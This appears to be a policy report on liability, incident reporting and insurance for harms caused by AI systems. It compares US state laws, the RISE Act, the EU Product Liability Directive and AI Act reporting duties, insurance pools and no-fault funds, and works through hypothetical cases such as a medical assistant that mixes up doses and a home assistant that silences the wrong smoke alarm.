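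Each of these states can accept reports made under federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own, although Illinois also requires the federal rules to mandate independent audits. A national reporting system could therefore replace the state ones without changing anyone's right to sue, provided that Congress preserved existing remedies, as the state laws do, rather than overriding state claims, as the RISE Act would.

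### A flaw found before anyone is hurt

Suppose a developer discovers, months after releasing an AI medical assistant, that the assistant occasionally copies one patient's medicine doses into another patient's record. Nobody has been hurt yet. The developer can warn hospitals and regulators at once, or it can keep quiet while it works on a fix. Before the fix is ready, a doctor relying on the assistant gives a patient ten times the right dose.

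| Law or proposal | Does it reward an early warning? | Can the patient recover from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | No | Yes, if she proves negligence or a defect |
| RISE Act | Yes, because updating the documents within 30 days preserves immunity | Generally no, unless the developer was reckless |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No, because its conditions end at release | Yes, unless she is one victim of a critical harm |
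| Strict liability | Only if the warning prevents injuries | Yes, without proving carelessness |

The state laws fail the first half of the test because the flaw has caused no injury and the assistant has not deceived anybody, so it is not a critical safety incident. Large developers must send regular summaries of catastrophic risks, but these cover only the developers' internal use of their own models. If the developer volunteers a warning anyway, the patient's lawyer can use it to show that the developer knew about the flaw in time to act.

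The RISE Act would lead the developer to publish the warning, and some hospitals would stop using the assistant. But the developer could meet the Act's conditions by adding a paragraph to its documents, and could keep selling the product. A court might call this reckless if the danger was serious enough. Otherwise the warning would shift the risk of liability to the doctor, who would find it harder to argue that trusting the assistant was reasonable. The patient's compensation would then depend on whether the doctor had been careless.

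Strict liability gives the patient the best chance of being paid. It also gives the developer a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly, and to warn hospitals if that would prevent injuries in the meantime. But it gives the developer no reason to tell competitors whose assistants might have the same flaw, because the developer doesn't pay for injuries those assistants cause.

SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the RISE Act and SB 3444 lack the narrower protection that Congress gave to warnings about the year 2000 bug. Under a similar rule, the patient could not use the developer's warning to prove that the assistant mixes up doses, so she would need an expert to test the assistant. The developer would risk less by warning people early and would still owe damages if it had been negligent. But testing might be difficult if the flaw appears once in 50,000 records and the developer has since replaced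 the model. In that case, the rule would work only if the developer also had to keep the old version and its logs.

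## European Union rules on product liability and AI incident reports

Under the American state laws, an injured person must still prove her case in the usual way. A new European Union law makes this easier, because a court must presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. Separate EU rules require AI companies to report serious incidents to regulators, and a detailed report could help the people suing them.

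### What counts as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

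Chatbots that give bad advice are harder to classify, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice. An AI company could cite this ruling if its chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, and the user could reply that the software itself had failed.

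A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings are not enough to make a dangerous product safe, so a developer could not escape liability just by listing a flaw in its system card. A company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect was caused by software under their control, including an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a model in the cloud may be as long as anyone uses it. Liability normally ends after 10 years, or after 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

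Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market from that day. The original text covered products released "after 9 December" and left earlier ones to the old law, so neither law clearly applied to products released on 9 December. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the date to 8 December. AI systems released before then stay under the old law unless a later change, such as a major update, is substantial enough to make them new products.

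In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) had finished adopting the directive. Another twelve had draft laws, and the law firm expected Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt theirs in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. The court would instead apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

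### A claim by an injured user

Suppose a woman in Croatia buys an AI home assistant in January 2027. It runs on an American developer's model that, like the hospital's records assistant, tends to substitute one target for another. In March an update lets the assistant control her smoke alarms. In May she asks it to silence a faulty alarm in the garage. The assistant cannot find that alarm, so it silences the one in her hallway, and that night a fire injures her.

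| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and lost earnings | €60,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €20,000 | If national law allows it |
| Furniture, and a laptop she uses for work and at home | €12,000 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos from the laptop | €1,000 | Yes |
| Recovering clients' files from the laptop | €7,000 | No |
| Tools she uses only for work | €5,000 | No |

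She can therefore claim up to €93,000 of her €105,000 in losses. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for claims about chatbots. Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses, so in the earlier example the patient could sue over her injury but the hospital could not sue over its databases.

The woman can sue the assistant's manufacturer, the developer of the model, or both, and can collect the full amount from either. If a company is based outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative instead. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

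She does not have to prove carelessness, but the companies can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew, so a developer cannot gain this defence by skipping tests that others know how to run. In this example the defence would probably fail, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card had described a similar substitution in July 2026. One company's disclosure can therefore deprive its competitors of the defence. It can also weaken the company's own defence in later cases, which gives developers a small reason not to publish.

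Member states can limit or remove this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for most products. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to sue in the country with the most favourable rules.

### When a court can order disclosure

To obtain evidence, the woman must present enough facts to make her claim plausible. She might show the court her instruction and the assistant's record of which alarm it turned off. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. She would probably get the logs from that night and any tests of whether the assistant acts on a different target from the one it was given. She would be less likely to get the wide range of internal emails that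 American discovery can produce.

In some ways the European rules require more of companies. A company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in an easily understandable form. Reed Smith adds that many member states do not treat messages to and from a company's in-house lawyers as privileged. A company that uses those lawyers to keep safety findings confidential, as Meta allegedly did, might therefore have less success in Europe.

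A trade secret does not automatically justify refusing to disclose a document. The court can limit who reads the document, restrict access to hearings or release only a redacted version, and these limits can continue after the case ends. Like American protective orders, they may keep other customers from learning about a flaw in the product.

The directive then makes some facts easier to prove.

| What happened | What the court presumes |
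|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

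The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If the developer refuses to hand over its logs, the court presumes a defect, but the woman still has to connect the defect to her injuries. Smoke injuries are typical of a silenced alarm, so she would probably succeed. A person who blamed a chatbot for worsening depression would find this much harder.

If the logs show what the assistant did but nobody can explain why, the last presumption may help the claimant. She would not have to explain how the model works, or even how its features make her case difficult to prove. The court decides whether the difficulty is excessive. Reed Smith reports that draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive.

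These rules are less useful if the company has already deleted its logs, because it has to disclose only evidence it holds. A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, but the law doesn't require logging for most AI products.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant who loses an opportunity because of a biased hiring system has to rely on other laws and would often need to prove fault.

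In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that courts would have presumed causation under certain conditions and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. To help find out whether they had a case, people could have requested such an order before suing, if the company had refused to provide the evidence. The Product Liability Directive requires disclosure only after proceedings begin.

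In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it in October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised Europe's approach to regulating AI. The article describes American pressure as a possible influence but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

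Members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the law was needed. Axel Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the proposal, called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). The consumer protection committee later described the law as premature and unnecessary. Reed Smith also thought that ordinary civil law and the new Product Liability Directive should be enough.

That view is reasonable for physical injuries, since no court has yet tested the new presumptions. It is weaker for the job applicant, who can't use the presumptions even if they work well. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended a broader law that would cover general-purpose AI and eventually all software. It recommended making this law a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and the slow adoption of the Product Liability Directive supports that choice. According to Bird & Bird's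 *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the Commission left open the possibility of another proposal.

### Reporting serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents whether or not anybody sues. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. A separate duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how these developers can meet their duty, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

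| Result of the incident | Deadline for high-risk systems | Deadline under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, and an early report can be incomplete. A provider of a high-risk system reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority must notify the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) generally requires a company that makes both the system and its underlying model to report to the Commission's AI Office instead. The provider must also investigate the incident, and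 must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. This rule could also preserve evidence for victims.

The duty for high-risk systems formally took effect in August 2026, but the same regulation postponed the rules that define those systems. Those rules will apply to hiring software and similar uses from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their providers substantially modify them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported this summer that the Commission had not finished the guidance on these reports that was due in August 2025.

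The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies. Under the code, developers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They describe the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and their response. They must also provide an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. They update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

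These reports would contain much more than the short statements that American states require. The five-day category might also have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a developer's internal tests, and the question could arise in the Commission's reported inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether claimants can use the reports

Signatories to the code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Article 73 contains no similar statement, and the code does not stop a national court from treating a report as evidence. The statement also offers little protection under the Product Liability Directive, because a claimant does not have to prove wrongdoing. If the developer's root-cause analysis shows that its model often substitutes one alarm for another, the woman can use that analysis to prove a defect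 even though the developer has admitted no fault.

A claimant is unlikely to get a company's incident report from the regulator, since the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But the claimant can ask the court to order the company to disclose its own copy, and neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive exempts incident reports from such disclosure. The 2026 regulation restricts the use of information that the AI Office gathers in its investigations, but it does not clearly cover incident reports.

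EU law is more protective of companies that confess to price-fixing in return for a lower fine. Courts cannot order them to give their confessions to people suing for damages, although claimants can still obtain documents that existed before the confession. The EU could protect the analysis in an AI incident report in the same way.

### How the rules affect a developer's choices

If a developer withholds its files in a lawsuit, the court presumes a defect. This presumption gives the developer a good reason to cooperate in court but little reason to warn anyone beforehand. Suppose victims of a flaw could claim €100 million in total, and there is a 40 percent chance that they will discover its cause and sue if the developer says nothing. Once in court, the developer has a 70 percent chance of losing if it hands over its files and a 90 percent chance if it withholds them, so it hands them over.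 Its expected cost from staying silent until then is 0.4 × 0.7 × €100 million = €28 million. If publishing a full account at the start raised the chance of a lawsuit to 90 percent, the expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.7 × €100 million = €63 million.

Making reports compulsory can change the developer's earlier decision. If a confidential report raised the chance of a lawsuit to 50 percent, for example because the regulator ordered a recall, it would cost the developer another €7 million on average. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Even if the company expected a fine of only a tenth of that, it would report if it thought the chance of being caught for not reporting was above about 12 percent.

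A developer might still make its report as vague as possible, because explaining the cause precisely would make the developer more likely to lose in court. The AI Office can ask for more information and fine companies for misleading answers, but it must first notice what is missing. Keeping the report's analysis out of court would remove much of the reason for vagueness. This would harm European claimants less than American ones, because Europeans could still rely on the directive's presumptions. Claimants would still need the original logs and test results, so developers would have to keep them.

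## Insurance, funds and no-fault schemes for people harmed by AI

European law makes it easier to win a case against an AI developer, but a successful claimant can collect only what the developer and its insurer can pay. Most companies buy ordinary liability insurance, which pays damages on their behalf up to a limit. Legislators could make this insurance compulsory, have an industry pool collect money from other developers after a disaster, or set up a no-fault fund financed by a levy. The state could also act as insurer of last resort and pay once private money has run out.

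| Option | Who pays | What the victim must prove | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability insurance | The developer's insurer up to the limit, then the developer | Negligence or a defect, causation and damage | Answers to a questionnaire beforehand, and the claim file afterwards |
| Compulsory insurance | The same, with a minimum limit | The same, unless the law also imposes strict liability | Possibly audits and test results, because a developer cannot operate without cover |
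| Industry pool | The developer first, then its competitors | The same as in a suit against the developer | Whatever competitors find out by monitoring one another |
| Levy-funded no-fault scheme | All developers | That an AI system caused the injury | Patterns across claims, but developers' files only if the law gives access |
| State as last resort | Taxpayers, unless developers pay fees in advance | Whatever the statute requires | Whatever the state demands in return |

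### The insurance market in 2026

Much of the insurance that covers AI today does so by accident. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI, such as general liability and cyber policies. Insurers did not include this risk in their prices, and many are now removing the coverage. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) cites reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and agents. Since January 2026, standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients had not checked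 their policies. If the hospital with the deleted allergy records had such an exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay the patient.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive and often narrow. Insurers also try to exclude large failures of the underlying models, because three developers supply more than 80 percent of the market and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. To apply this exclusion, an insurer has to determine whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

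The largest developers need far more than $50 million in cover. According to Tufts Now, OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need, and some AI companies have considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money to pay claims. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Under self-insurance, victims depend on the company's finances, and no outside insurer examines the company's systems.

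Insurers lack the loss data they would need to offer more cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six criteria for an insurable risk, one of which is that insurers can assess how likely and how severe losses are. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that companies do not have to report many AI incidents. Cyber insurers had the same problem. They began by covering mostly data breaches, because state laws required companies to report those. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 still caught them unprepared, and they then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

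### Why insurers collect safety information and keep it private

An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to ask how AI systems fail. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test customers' AI agents, examine their safeguards and incident logs, and require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A developer might give an insurer information it would never publish, because it gets cover in return.

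Insurers have two reasons to keep incident information private. Loss data help them set prices, so sharing the data helps their competitors. Insurers also pay much of any award, so they share the developer's interest in keeping damaging reports from plaintiffs. But this secrecy can hurt insurers too. When lawyers don't put the findings of breach investigations in writing, insurers also learn less about which safeguards work.

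American law lets insurers pool claims data without breaking antitrust rules, but major cyber insurers did not form a partnership to do so until 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose by sharing, because the technology changes so fast that data soon lose their value. An insurer might equally decide, for the same reason, to keep its newest data to itself.

Anaesthesia is insurers' best example of successful sharing. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers let the anaesthetists' professional society study their closed claims, and anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better drugs and equipment probably contributed. Sharing a closed claim cannot damage the defence in that case, but claims often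 take years to close, and an AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

Cristian Trout and colleagues do not expect voluntary sharing to reveal the most embarrassing near misses, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Three of them, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents and would benefit from a larger insurance market. Their call for compulsory disclosure is more persuasive because Schwarcz and Wolff, who are much more sceptical about insurance, support it too.

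Researchers disagree about whether insurance makes companies safer. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers often rely on questionnaires because customers dislike intrusive inspections, and that companies with better security rarely pay much less. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference insurers caused.

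### Weil's proposal to charge for disasters in advance

Neither a lawsuit nor an insurance policy can make a developer pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer and its insurers have. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for part of that risk before a catastrophe happens, by charging them punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe.

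In an invented example, running an AI agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but nobody could collect compensation for the catastrophe if it happened. The same weakness also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller accident with $10 million of damage. To make the developer bear the $100 million before any catastrophe, a court would have to add $500 million to the award for the smaller accident, because the developer would pay that award only one time in five.

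Weil would limit these damages to cases where the best further precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his argument, acknowledges that current law is an obstacle, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness and no precedent bases them on harm that has not happened. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea. He would combine it with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

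The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. If the chance of a smaller accident were 0.1 percent instead of 20 percent, the extra award would have to be $100 billion, which few developers could pay. If the catastrophe came without any warning, there would be no earlier case in which to award it. Weil (2024) concedes this in *The limits of liability*. A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore base the award mainly on how closely the two risks are connected, and he sees compulsory insurance as a safeguard where developers do not expect warnings.

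Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections. The damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, accidents that reliably indicate a larger risk may be hard to find, juries would estimate that risk inconsistently, and a developer might hire better lawyers instead of improving safety. The inconsistency of juries seems the most serious objection, because in the example a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would award $5 billion instead of $500 million.

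Weil's rule could also make developers more secretive. An engineer's note explaining that a $10 million accident had nearly become a disaster would be worth $500 million to the plaintiff, so developers would have a strong reason to prevent engineers from writing such notes.

### Trout's proposals and a pool of competitors

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying more of the nuclear system, in which every reactor owner helps to pay for a serious accident and the law caps the total. The developer alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves, but he doubts that raising it far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would make them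 more careful.

He argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium makes them pay for that danger now. Insurers would have to study the technology closely, since there are few past disasters to base prices on. They would also have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so a developer that disliked inspections could not switch to a more lenient insurer. In support, Trout and colleagues point out that, in the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers were roughly right.

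Insurers may find AI models harder to inspect than nuclear reactors, because a developer can change a model overnight, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. There is also no sign that insurers would offer anything close to $200 billion in coverage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts that suitable insurance is unlikely to appear by itself. He recommends a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks that would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because that would not bring in an independent inspector.

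*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes an industry pool that would not require developers to run an insurer. If one developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, which regulators might estimate from computing power and AI revenue. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another and share safety techniques. But computing power and revenue mainly measure size, so a large, careful developer would pay more than a small, reckless one. Developers would also need access to competitors' systems to monitor them properly, and Friedman's summary does not explain how they would get it.

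For risks too large for any insurer, Trout suggests a state programme that charges developers a fee each time they train a powerful model. The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that prove more common than the participants predicted. The government could also leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

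Trout admits that the survey method needs more testing. It rewards experts for giving their honest opinions, but those opinions can all be wrong in the same direction. He sees it as an advantage that developers could reveal how dangerous they think a system is without giving away sensitive details. For other developers, this is also the main weakness, because they cannot correct a flaw if they know only its estimated probability.

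### Four ways to pay for a $5 billion loss

Suppose a faulty update to a medical agent corrupts dose records in hundreds of hospitals and injures 10,000 patients. Their losses average $500,000, or $5 billion in total. The developer has $500 million of insurance and can pay another $1 billion before it goes bankrupt. The comparison below rests on these further assumptions:

- Under negligence, 6,000 patients sue and settle for 40 percent of their losses, because they might fail to prove carelessness. Their lawyers take a third.
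- Under strict liability, 9,000 claim their full losses. The law requires the same $500 million of insurance, and lawyers take 20 percent.
- The industry pool pays whatever the developer still owes under strict liability.
- The no-fault fund pays 9,500 patients 80 percent of their losses, with no deduction for lawyers. It costs $200 million to run and recovers as much as it can from the developer and its insurer.

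| | Negligence suits | Strict liability, compulsory insurance | Industry pool | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and insurer pay | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Other developers pay | Nothing | Nothing | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Patients receive | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Average per patient paid | $133,000 | $133,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
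| Assumed wait | 5 years | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Who gets the findings | The patients' lawyers, and the public if the case reaches trial | The insurer, and lawyers if there is a dispute | Competitors, and lawyers if there is a dispute | The fund, which publishes them |

Strict liability helps another 3,000 patients but does not raise the average payment, because the developer runs out of money. Requiring more insurance would help if insurers offered it. With $3 billion of cover, patients would receive $3.2 billion. The pool removes the shortage, but the assumed wait in the table is longer because its members might dispute their shares.

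If the developer were rich enough to pay the full $4.5 billion it owed under strict liability, patients would receive $3.6 billion without any help from competitors. For the largest AI companies, a pool would therefore matter mainly after a much bigger disaster.

A one-year wait for the no-fault fund is optimistic, because the American vaccine programme takes two to three years and handles far fewer claims. The fund could save time by deciding once whether the update could cause these injuries, then checking only each patient's records.

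Negligence suits could still reveal more about who at the company knew of the danger. The fund would reveal as much only if it could demand internal messages and question staff. Strict liability suits might reveal less than either, because patients could win without those messages.

Much of the $5 billion may also be medical bills that patients' own health insurance covers. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that wider strict liability would duplicate this insurance, and that consumers would pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. They would be worse off unless the safety gain was worth the extra cost. A no-fault fund could avoid some of the duplication by paying only for losses that other insurance does not cover, though health insurers would then bear costs that the developer caused.

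### A lower contribution for full disclosure

A no-fault fund can pay patients first and then reward the developer for openness by reducing its contribution. In the example, the developer and its insurer owe the fund $1.5 billion. The law could cut this by 40 percent, to $900 million, but only if the developer disclosed everything. Other developers would cover the remaining $600 million through the levy. Patients would receive $3.8 billion either way. British insurers similarly pay people injured by self-driving cars before anyone settles who was responsible.

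To earn the discount, the developer would have to report the problem promptly, keep the faulty version and its logs, and hand over its test results and records of earlier near misses. The fund would publish the technical findings without patients' details or anything that would help an attacker. Patients who accepted payment would give up their right to sue the developer, except over deliberate concealment, so a developer that reported honestly would not face further claims from them.

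The discount for disclosure has to be larger than the developer's chance of escaping detection if it stays silent. If the fund had a 70 percent chance of tracing the injuries to the update without help, silence would cost the developer $1.05 billion on average and disclosure $900 million. If that chance were only 30 percent, silence would cost $450 million on average, so the discount would have to exceed 70 percent, and competitors would pay most of the developer's bill. Audits and whistleblower protection make detection more likely, so a smaller discount is enough. A penalty on top of the $1.5 billion would not help, because this developer would have no money left to pay it.

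The insurer might still prefer silence. Insurance normally pays first, so after disclosure the insurer would owe its full $500 million and the developer would keep the whole discount. If both stayed silent, the insurer would pay $350 million on average, so an insurer that controlled the developer's defence could advise against disclosure. Dividing the discount in proportion to what each would otherwise owe would solve this. After disclosure, the insurer would owe $300 million and the developer $600 million, each less than it could expect to pay if both stayed silent.

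A discount also weakens the incentive to be safe, because the developer pays less for the harm it caused and competitors that may have been more careful pay more. Legislators could limit this by refusing the discount to a developer that knew about the danger and released the update anyway. But that developer would then have no reason to admit what it knew, even though its records are the ones other companies most need to see.

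### False reports and unknown causes

A developer might try to earn the discount with a misleading report, for example by blaming the hospitals' software or leaving out an earlier near miss. The fund would need the original logs as well as the developer's explanation, and it could make the discount provisional for five years. If a whistleblower or a later audit exposed a deliberate omission, the developer would owe the $600 million after all. The developer should keep the discount if it makes an honest mistake and corrects it promptly. Otherwise, its lawyers will advise it to report only what it can prove.

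Some patients might also file false claims. Examining 11,500 files at $10,000 each would cost the fund $115 million, which is worthwhile if it stops at least 288 false claims averaging $400,000. Careful checks would delay payment to patients with valid claims, so the fund could pay urgent medical costs at once and the rest after the review.

Honest claimants may also be unable to tell whether the update caused their injuries. Suppose the hospitals normally have 12,000 similar dosing injuries a year and now have 22,000, but nobody can tell which 10,000 the update caused. The chance that it caused any given patient's injury is about 45 percent, so a fund that required proof on the balance of probabilities (more than 50 percent) would pay nobody. If the normal number were 4,000 and the update still caused 10,000 more, the chance would be about 71 percent, and the fund would pay all 14,000 patients,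 including the 4,000 whom the update did not hurt.

The fund could instead pay each of the 22,000 patients about 45 percent of the usual $400,000, or about $182,000. The total would be $4 billion, the same as full payment to the right 10,000 people, but those 10,000 would each get less than half the usual amount. Legislators might accept this when the evidence never existed. If the developer had deleted logs that the law required it to keep, the fund could pay every plausible claim in full at the developer's expense, until the developer's money ran out. If a hospital had lawfully chosen not to store its logs, neither it nor the developer should lose money for protecting patients' privacy.
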